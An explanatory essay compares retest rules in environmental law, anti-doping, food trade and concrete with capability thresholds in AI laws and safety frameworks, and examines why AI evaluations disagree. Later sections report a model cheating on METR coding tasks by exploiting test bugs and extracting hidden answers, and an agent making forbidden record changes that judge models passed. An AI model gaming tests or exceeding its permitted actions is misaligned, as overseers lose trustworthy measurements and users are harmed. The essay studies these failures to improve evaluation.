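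Pregerson reasoned that the permit system depends on self-monitoring. A company officer certifies each report under threat of prosecution, and Congress wanted enforcement to avoid long arguments about facts. Citizens' groups can read the published reports but not the laboratory's notebooks, so they would risk suing and then losing when the company revealed an error. Pregerson was most concerned that allowing laboratory error as a defence would reward "sloppy laboratory practices", since a careless laboratory would always have mistakes to point to.

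The Supreme Court vacated the decision on other grounds. The Ninth Circuit reinstated it in July 1988, but required the plaintiffs to prove that the violations were continuing or reasonably likely to recur (law reporter ELR's summary, *Sierra Club v. Union Oil Co. of Cal*, 1988). The Sierra Club's lawyer thought he could meet this new condition with the same kind of evidence. He told the Associated Press that the company had admitted numerous recent violations in its own reports (Los Angeles Times, *Appeals Court Reinstates Decision That Union Oil Co. Violated Clean Water Laws*, 1988).

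The other case concerned Allegheny Ludlum, a steelmaker in western Pennsylvania that had reported too much zinc in its wastewater. In February 1996 it began to suspect its own laboratory, so it split wastewater samples between that laboratory and two outside ones. The outside laboratories agreed with each other on much lower figures. To find out why, the company sent each of them two sets of samples the following month. One set was untreated. Allegheny's laboratory had already "digested" the other, which means breaking the sample down chemically before measuring the metal. The outside laboratories found little zinc in the samples they digested themselves, but as much as Allegheny had in the samples it had digested. The company concluded that a contaminated chemical used in digestion was adding zinc. After it replaced the chemical, it reported no more zinc violations.

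The trial judge refused to consider this as a defence to liability and, after a trial that also covered many other violations, imposed a penalty of $8,244,670. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, sent the zinc claims back for a decision on the evidence. Becker (2004), in *United States of America v. Allegheny Ludlum Corporation*, agreed that a company's report is enough to establish a violation if nobody rebuts it, but said it isn't conclusive because the law punishes the discharge itself rather than the reported figure. The government had argued that liability under the Act is strict. Becker replied that strict liability means the government doesn't have to prove what the company intended, but it must still prove that too much zinc went into the river.

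He limited the defence to errors that made discharges look worse than they were. A company that underreports has still polluted, and its laboratory's mistake shows only that the company didn't know. He thought overreporting was almost certainly unintentional, since no company wants to be fined for zinc it didn't discharge. Laboratory carelessness can still be penalised, because inaccurate monitoring is a separate violation.

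Becker's point about incentives is convincing when the company files its report, but less so once someone sues, because the company then has reason to look for errors only in the reports that show violations. Suppose a plant's true discharge is 95 units, the limit is 100, and the laboratory's results have a standard deviation of 5. About one report in six will be over the limit by chance. If the true discharge is 105, about one report in six will be under the limit, and the company will leave those reports alone. If companies could excuse an exceedance by showing only that measurements vary, they would correct only the errors that hurt them.

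The trial courts that had accepted the defence in principle guarded against this by demanding direct evidence of a particular error. None of the companies in the cases that Becker reviewed had produced enough evidence to get to trial. One had offered letters saying that it "felt" or "believed" its laboratory was wrong. Another, Elf Atochem, had split samples with outside laboratories for six months and found large differences, but its own results were sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Allegheny had found a consistent error in one direction and traced it to one step by experiment. But the original wastewater had been discharged and could not be retested. The experiment showed what was wrong in early 1996, and the company still had to persuade a court that the same contamination had affected earlier reports. When setting the penalty, the trial judge had found it "not credible" that such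 an error would persist.

### An athlete's second sample

Anti-doping officials avoid that difficulty by keeping part of the original sample. They divide an athlete's urine into two sealed bottles, A and B, and the laboratory tests A first. If A contains a banned substance, the athlete can have B tested and can attend or send a representative. The case fails if B does not confirm the finding, and the athlete doesn't have to explain why the results differ. In 2006 the American sprinter Marion Jones avoided a ban when her B sample did not confirm a finding of the blood-boosting drug EPO.

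This rule is far more generous than FDA's, but it misses more drug use than a single test would. If each test has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that is present, and the tests are independent, both will detect it only 81% of the time. The rule makes sense if wrongly banning an athlete is considered worse than missing some who cheat. It would make less sense for drug batches, because wrongly rejecting a batch costs the company money, while wrongly releasing one may harm patients.

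The B sample protects well against a mislabelled bottle or contamination of one portion, but much less against a flaw in the method, because the same laboratory normally tests both bottles in the same way. An athlete with two positive results therefore has to challenge the procedure. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, the rulebook that most sports follow, arbitrators presume that an accredited laboratory complied with the international standard for laboratories. The athlete can rebut this by showing, on the balance of probabilities, that the laboratory departed from the standard in a way that could reasonably have caused the positive finding. The anti-doping organisation then has to prove that the departure did not cause the finding.

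The athlete has less to prove than Barr or Allegheny, since a plausible cause is enough to shift the burden of proof, but more than the buyers in *Veba*, who did not have to show that the wrong method had made any difference. For example, a missing signature on a form won't help an athlete if it could not have affected the chemistry.

In 2007, arbitrators rejected a laboratory's measurement of Floyd Landis's testosterone ratio because of how the laboratory had performed it. Landis, who had finished first in the 2006 Tour de France, still lost his title. A majority of the arbitrators upheld the violation on the basis of a separate test, which used carbon isotopes to show that testosterone had come from outside his body.

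In anti-doping, a later test can overturn a negative result. Anti-doping bodies can store samples and retest them for up to ten years, and the International Olympic Committee has taken medals from athletes at the 2008 and 2012 Games after newer methods found drugs that the original tests had missed. Nobody had to show that the first laboratory made an error, because the athletes had broken a rule against having the drug in their bodies, whether or not anyone could detect it at the time.

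### Retests agreed in advance

Parties that expect disagreements can decide beforehand when to run a second test and how to use its result. Fuel traders do this under ISO 4259, and governments have a similar procedure for food. Suppose an exporting country certifies a shipment of nuts and the importing country's laboratory finds too much of a toxin. Under Codex guidelines on disputed test results, the two authorities first exchange information about their methods and results and check whether measurement uncertainty explains the difference. If that doesn't settle the matter, they can have a laboratory analyse a reserve sample, which officials set aside when they sampled the shipment, under arrangements both countries accept.

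Neither country has to prove that the other's laboratory made a mistake before the reserve sample is used, and neither can keep taking new samples until it gets a result it likes. But a reserve sample can resolve only disagreements between laboratories. It can't show whether the first sampling was representative, because it came from the same sampling. Some mould toxins are concentrated in a few nuts in a large shipment, so a new sample from the same ship could give a very different result even if nobody made an error.

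Under ACI 318, the American Concrete Institute's building code, concrete that fails its first strength test can still be considered structurally adequate if it passes a second test, which measures the strength of the concrete in the building. For the first test, a laboratory makes small cylinders from the concrete as it arrives, cures them under standard conditions and crushes them, usually after 28 days. If the specified strength is 4,000 pounds per square inch (psi), a result below 3,500 psi fails. By the time the result is known, the concrete is part of a building, and tearing it out because of a badly made cylinder would be very expensive. If the low result casts doubt on the structure's safety, the engineer can have three cores drilled from the part of the building in question. The concrete passes if the cores average at least 85% of the specified strength and none is below 75%.

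For 4,000 psi concrete, those limits are 3,400 and 3,000 psi. Suppose the cylinders gave 3,400, which is a failure, and the cores give 3,600, 3,500 and 3,150. The cores average 3,417, so the concrete passes at almost the same strength that failed before. The limit is lower for cores because sound concrete tends to give weaker cores than cylinders. Drilling can damage a core, and concrete in a building cures under worse conditions than a cylinder in a laboratory. The core test also checks only whether the structure is strong enough, so a supplier who promised 4,000 psi concrete may still not have delivered it.

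The code allows more cores if the first ones give erratic results, but a contractor can't keep drilling until three good cores turn up. If doubt remains, the engineer may have to load the structure and see how it behaves.

The table compares what each of these rules requires before a new result can change the outcome.

| Rule | Who may retest | Sample | Method | What the new result or the party must show | Who can benefit |
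|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug release, FDA guidance | The manufacturer, up to a preset number of times | The original; a new one only with good reason | The same validated method | A laboratory error, or a full investigation showing that the failure does not reflect the batch | Manufacturer |
| Drug disputes, USP | The manufacturer or the regulator | A sample of the drug in dispute | The official method | An official result, which prevails over one from an alternative method | Either side |
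| Water permits, Third Circuit | The permit holder | Later wastewater, if the original is gone | Comparison with outside laboratories, for example | Direct evidence of an error that caused overreporting | Permit holder |
| Water permits, Ninth Circuit | A retest cannot excuse a reported exceedance | None | None | Sampling error is no defence | Nobody |
| Anti-doping B sample | The athlete or the anti-doping body | The sealed second part of the original | The same, normally in the same laboratory | Failure to confirm the A result | Athlete |
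| Food trade, Codex | The two countries, by agreement | A reserve sample | One that both accept | A difference that comparing the first results did not resolve | Either side |
| Concrete, ACI 318 | The engineer or contractor | Three cores from the doubtful area | Crushing the cores | An average of at least 85% of specified strength, with no core below 75% | Contractor |

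## Which tests do AI laws and company safety frameworks name?

Nobody has named a first test for most AI thresholds, so a rule about retests would not yet be useful for them. The laws that cover the most advanced AI systems set a numerical threshold only for training computation. A few developers have written a benchmark and a pass mark into their safety policies. The thresholds for the most dangerous skills, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, are described in words, and developers choose which tests show whether a model meets them.

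### Counting the operations used in training

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers can estimate it before they start training because they have to reserve the hardware. Unlike a capability score, it doesn't depend on how well testers elicit the model's abilities.

The EU's AI Act treats training compute as evidence of capability. It puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Under Article 51, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The article doesn't say which benchmarks. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, according to the reference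 site artificialintelligenceact.eu. This definition would be hard to apply without a named test, so Article 51 adds a rebuttable presumption that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. The company must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting this threshold, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

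The guidelines, which the Commission published in July 2025, allow two ways of counting. A company can multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved on average. Or it can work from the model's design. For most language models, a standard approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. For an invented model with 110 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

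6 × (1.1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9.9 × 10²⁴

This is just under the threshold, but the guidelines allow an error of up to 30%, so the true figure could be almost 1.3 × 10²⁵. If the company's best estimate decides the matter, the presumption doesn't apply to the model. With a guard band as wide as the permitted error, any estimate above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ would trigger the presumption. The accuracy requirement doesn't determine which of these two decision rules applies. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the guidelines are not binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

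Under the Act's recitals, the total includes the computation used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune a model after its main training. If the company in the example used just 2 × 10²³ more operations for fine-tuning, its total would be 1.01 × 10²⁵.

Under Article 52, a company over the threshold can still argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission decides whether the arguments are good enough. A company might show, for example, that an inefficient training run produced a model well behind the leaders. This should become easier as the leaders improve, unless the Commission uses its power under Article 51 to raise the threshold. The threshold is the best-specified test in AI law, but the Act doesn't name a test for settling such a dispute, which would require comparing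 the model with its rivals.

A model below the 10²⁵ compute threshold can still face the extra duties. The Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the model's size, its training data, and whether it handles images as well as text. EPA also accepts evidence other than the named test, but only to indicate what that test would have shown. In the EU, other evidence can override the compute figure because compute is only a stand-in for capability.

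California and New York use a higher figure and treat it differently. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same number.

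| Law | Training compute | Other conditions | Can a company rebut the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | None | Yes, by showing that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | More than 10²⁶ | Computing costs above $100 million | No |

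California's compute count works like one of Codex's defining methods. The law defines a frontier model by its training compute, so a developer can't escape the law by proving that its model is weak. New York's original text also covered some models below 10²⁶ operations. If a developer used a frontier model to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation, the smaller model counted once its computing costs passed $5 million. This closed a gap, because distillation can transfer much of a large model's skill with a fraction of the computation. Later amendments brought the New York act much closer to California's, including by adopting its revenue condition.

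Training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy in which the company sets its capability thresholds, observes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training. This is a serious problem if a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations is supposed to mark the point at which models become dangerous, but less so if it only decides which companies have to examine their models more closely, since a rough filter is good enough for that. The law, or someone else, then has to say what the closer examination consists of. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations.

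### California's duty to keep a promise

California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own capability tests. Large developers must publish and follow a frontier safety framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the non-profit SaferAI, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

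This makes a framework somewhat like the contracts in *Veba* and *Septo*, because the developer has to keep to what it wrote. But an oil buyer can refuse to sign a vague specification, whereas a developer writes its framework alone and has a reason to keep the wording loose. Suppose one developer promises to add safeguards if a model solves half the tasks in version 2 of a named benchmark, with ten attempts at each. A regulator could prove from the test logs that it broke this promise. If another developer promises to consider all the relevant evidence, a regulator would struggle to prove that it hadn't. The more precise developer therefore faces more legal risk, even though its promise is worth more to the public.

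OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. In it, the company promises to run a set of automated evaluations before deployment and to decide in advance which scores suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. But the final determination "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". California could probably fine OpenAI for skipping the evaluations, but it would have much more trouble showing that OpenAI had run them and reached the wrong conclusion.

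### Benchmarks with a pass mark

Magic, a start-up that builds AI models for programming, adopted a much more precise rule in July 2024. If one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, Magic would have to add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy before releasing the model or developing it much further. Those evaluations, rather than the LiveCodeBench score, would test whether the model was dangerous.

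Even this rule was incomplete, because a model's LiveCodeBench score depends on which months' problems the tester uses. New problems are added regularly so that models can't have memorised the answers. The score that Magic had chosen as a sign of unusual ability was also soon within reach of any leading developer. In January 2025, six months after Magic published its policy, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported 65.9% for its R1 model. Magic's promise covered only its own models, so DeepSeek's score had no effect on it.

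xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a limit on dishonesty in its risk management framework of August 2025. It would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate on a benchmark called MASK was below one in two. MASK first asks a model neutral questions to find out what it believes. It then puts the model in situations that give it a reason to say something else, such as writing publicity for a company with something to hide, and counts how often the model contradicts its own belief.

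xAI reported a rate of 43% for Grok 4 and, in November 2025, 49% for the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1. Both pass. If the test had 1,000 questions, though, chance variation alone would give the second figure an expanded uncertainty of about three percentage points. Simple acceptance lets 49% through, but a guard band of that width would have lowered the highest passing rate to about 47% and stopped the release. The limit is also generous, since a model that lies in almost half of these situations is acceptable. Still, outsiders can make both criticisms only because xAI named a benchmark and a number.

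### Thresholds written in words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks that use flaws the software's makers don't yet know about), whatever their severity, for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a general goal.

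Two experts could watch the same model at work and disagree about whether it meets these conditions, because the framework doesn't define how many systems count as "many" or how different an attack must be from earlier ones to count as "novel". The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about the High level, which requires a model to automate parts of an attack. The post points out that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything, so a dangerous model could fall short of the definition.

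OpenAI connects these descriptions to tests through "indicative thresholds", which are benchmark scores that suggest a model may have crossed the line and give the company a reason to investigate. A low score can end the inquiry. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed the line or ask for a closer study by human experts or outside testers. It also recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice.

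OpenAI's framework relies on benchmarks most heavily to show that a model is below a threshold, which is the conclusion they are least able to support, since a low score may only mean that testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. OpenAI partly compensates with precautionary designation, which means treating a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule it out. But someone still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and the framework sets no numerical standard for that.

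Some verbal thresholds contain numbers but still lack a test. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy describes its threshold for AI research and development as "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with better ways of using it. The acceleration is dramatic enough if one year brings as much progress as two years did, on average, between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated the earlier pace at 35-fold a year, so a model would cross the threshold by helping to bring about roughly thousandfold growth in a year. The company rewrote its policy in 2026 but kept a sustained twofold acceleration as the measure.

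OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement addresses the same danger, but one of its two criteria is a fivefold acceleration. A model meets that criterion if it produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months. The two companies measure progress differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. If they are taken at face value, a laboratory that tripled its rate of progress would exceed Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold criterion.

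Either company would find it difficult to measure such an acceleration. Progress might speed up because of a new data centre or more staff, so someone has to estimate how fast it would have been without AI. Employees' impressions can also mislead. If AI doubles the speed of programming, and programming is half of a research team's work, the team gets only a third faster. Its members could accurately report that AI had doubled their coding speed even though the laboratory was still far below either threshold.

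### What decided recent cases

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than OpenAI's previous model, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened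 browser to run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, and much closer to the harm OpenAI is worried about than any benchmark score. But the expert assessments that OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system, and a sceptic could ask whether that counts as "many" critical systems, as the definition requires. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. Another developer with the same wording and results could have decided otherwise without obviously breaking its policy.

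Seven months earlier, benchmarks had played a larger part. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a programming model, reports that the model was the first to pass all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI called those passes "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level, but treated the model as High as a precaution.

The report fills in much of the detail the framework leaves out. For its hacking puzzles, OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each and credited the model if at least one attempt in 12 succeeded. For a test of attacks on web applications, it instead measured the average success of single attempts, to see how consistent the model was. It ran only 34 of that benchmark's 40 tasks because of technical problems. These choices may all be sensible, but a reader learns about them along with the result, whereas a fuel buyer would insist on settling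 them before the ship was loaded.

Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, another threshold in its policy at the time. According to the February 2026 system card, the model did so well on most of the automated evaluations that they could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

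The survey is useful evidence because these employees used the model for real research and knew what the job involved, which no benchmark captures well. But it covered only 16 people. If one in six of all Anthropic's researchers had believed that the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still have included none of them about 5% of the time. The employees also had an interest in the company's success, and a different time limit or definition of "entry-level" might have changed their answers. An outside tester who doubted the result could not repeat the survey, because only Anthropic's staff had used the model in Anthropic's own research.

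### How much the frameworks settle

The SaferAI study scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, mostly taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

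The researchers also scored a hypothetical company that matched the best of the 12 companies on each criterion. It would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes thresholds. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but they would find fewer good practices to copy on thresholds.

Few of the frameworks gave anyone outside the decision a firm role in checking it. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the study describes independent oversight as largely absent. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises outside evaluation of a model's capabilities only if it decides that deeper testing is warranted, and then only "when available and feasible". Getting an independent expert opinion on its evidence is also optional. Under these terms, nobody outside the company needs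 to approve a test's design before the company relies on its result.

The scores depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria, which it took from a scheme it had helped to develop. The researchers assessed companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than their practices, and several companies have revised those policies since. But the finding about vague thresholds doesn't depend on the scoring, and anyone can check it by reading the definitions.

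### Why developers leave the test open

Developers have a practical reason not to name a test, because benchmarks become saturated. This happens when the leading models score so highly that a benchmark can't distinguish between them or measure how much further their abilities go. OpenAI introduced a new test of attacks on simulated networks in April 2025 and had enlarged it three times by February 2026. In July 2025 it also replaced some of its hacking puzzles, partly because they had become trivial. If its April 2025 framework had named the puzzles then in use, three months later OpenAI would have had to rely on a test it considered inadequate.

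Saturation is a good argument against naming one benchmark permanently, but a weaker argument against naming any test at all. Once a benchmark is saturated, a fixed pass mark is too strict because every new model passes it and triggers the safeguards, including models that may not need them. That is expensive for the developer, but it doesn't expose the public to a model without safeguards. The public is at greater risk when a model fails an old test but has a dangerous skill that the test never covered. A framework can deal with this risk by letting other evidence put a model over the threshold but not take it back under.

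Developers could also name the test separately for each model. Before testing began, the developer would record the benchmark version, the harness, the number of attempts and the decision rule, and give a copy to a regulator or auditor. It could choose a harder benchmark for the next model. The tasks could stay secret so that nobody could train a model on them. OpenAI already sets its indicative scores in advance, so it would mainly need to deposit them with someone else and state what follows if a model exceeds them.

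That would still leave the thresholds open to change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* because the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted its systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It has also suggested that companies base shared limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026). New thresholds may well be better, but SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their commitments in earlier revisions without a clear justification. If a developer changes the threshold and the test at the same time, outsiders can't tell whether a new model falls below the threshold because it is safer or because the threshold has changed.

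## Why do evaluations of the same AI system disagree?

Even if a developer keeps a threshold fixed, a model's score depends on how testers run and mark the test. More attempts would reduce the random variation in the 20-attempt example, but they wouldn't remove differences caused by testers' choices. In 2026, different choices led to results for the same model that would fall on opposite sides of many plausible thresholds.

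### How should cheating count?

In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published three estimates of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need for the task. It does not measure how long the model can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR set the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

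Sol cheated on some of them. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests METR used for marking. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and its estimate depended on how it marked those attempts:

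| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable, because the model didn't do the work the task was meant to test, but nobody knows whether it could have done that work honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with programming it never did, although cheating does show a different skill, which might be the one that matters in a test of hacking. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. The two higher figures are also extrapolations far beyond anything METR tested, since the longest tasks take a person about a day.

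If a framework set its threshold at 24 hours, Sol would be under it by METR's usual scoring rule and over it by either of the others. Even under the usual rule, the confidence interval includes 24 hours, so the framework would still need a decision rule after choosing a scoring rule.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, which developed Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post, although METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.

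### Two harnesses on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The first, the Standard harness, lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The second, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When a conversation gets too long, the Provider Adapter replaces the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction.

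OpenAI had investigated these features two months earlier, after GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly on the same benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

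Astra's two headline scores differ in more than the harness, because ARC Prize obtained them at different settings for how much the model reasons. Scores at the same setting give a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

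ARC Prize uses the Standard figure to compare models because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The Center for AI Safety takes a similar approach in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which tests all models on a programming benchmark with one simple harness rather than each developer's own. OpenAI instead recommends comparing models using the settings it deploys in its own products. A shared harness is fair in that every model gets the same tools, but it can disadvantage a model trained to rely on retained reasoning.

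Which harness is better depends on the threshold. The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a shared harness suits that comparison. A threshold for dangerous skills concerns what someone could do with the model, and a customer using OpenAI's programming interface can turn on the same two settings, so a low score under the Standard harness would be weak evidence of safety. OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer the higher ARC-AGI-3 score. If a high score had triggered expensive safeguards, OpenAI would have had a reason to prefer the harness that gave the lower score.

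Comparing scores from different harnesses can also mislead readers. TNW reports that many outlets, itself included, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

### When the test itself is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that models had increasingly seen the benchmark's contents in training. OpenAI had also reviewed 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions.

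These two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the problem never mentions, a skilled model that picks another name will fail, while a weaker one that saw the original solution in training will pass. The extent of these faults is hard to estimate because OpenAI looked at problems that models tended to fail, and reviewing those will reveal tests that are too strict more easily than tests that let bad solutions through.

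OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months, starting before the recommendation. OpenAI then reviewed that benchmark too, found that roughly 30% of the tasks were flawed, and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

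If 30% of the public tasks are flawed, only 70% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the flawed ones. It might have guessed what a vague task wanted or known the answer. Some of the rise from 23.3% was probably real progress, but we can't tell how much from the pass rates alone.

A safety framework that adopted OpenAI's recommendation in February would have named a test that OpenAI rejected later that year. Both sides in *Veba* knew how the specified method compared with the better one, but companies had already used these benchmarks to report progress when the faults came to light.

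### Who marks the answers

When no answer key exists, developers often ask another AI model to read the transcript and decide whether the system did its job. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) measured what difference this makes on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. The agent can change records in a database and has a written policy on which changes to allow.

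Im ran 90 tasks with two agent models under four arrangements of safeguards, three times each, for a total of 2,160 episodes. He marked every episode in four ways. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, read the transcript without the key. The same judge marked the episodes again, this time with the policy document. Finally, a rule checked only whether the agent had changed a record when the key expected a change.

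When the judge without the policy marked the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. Im's counts imply that the judge was much more lenient, passing about 96% of episodes while the benchmark passed about 53%. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the benchmark about 53% of the time, so reading the transcripts raised agreement by only about three percentage points.

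To find out whether the benchmark's scoring or the judge was right, two people marked a sample of 120 episodes without seeing any automated verdict. They separately assessed whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had complied with the policy, and whether it had been right to change a record or leave it alone. After weighting the sample to represent all the episodes, Im found that the benchmark's scoring agreed with them 82% of the time on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, while the judge agreed with them 58% of the time.

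The sample included 11 episodes in which the agent made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation that the policy said it must not cancel. The judge passed all 11, perhaps because the conversations ended politely. Im then tried longer transcripts and stronger judges:

| Marked by | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, full transcript | 10 | 1 |
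| GPT-5.6 Sol, full transcript | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy as well | 0 | 40 |
| The benchmark's answer key | 0 | 9 |

When given the policy, the strongest judge caught every forbidden change, but mainly because it rejected nearly everything it reviewed. Specifying only "an AI judge" in a framework would therefore do little to determine the verdict, which also depends on which model is used and what it is given to read.

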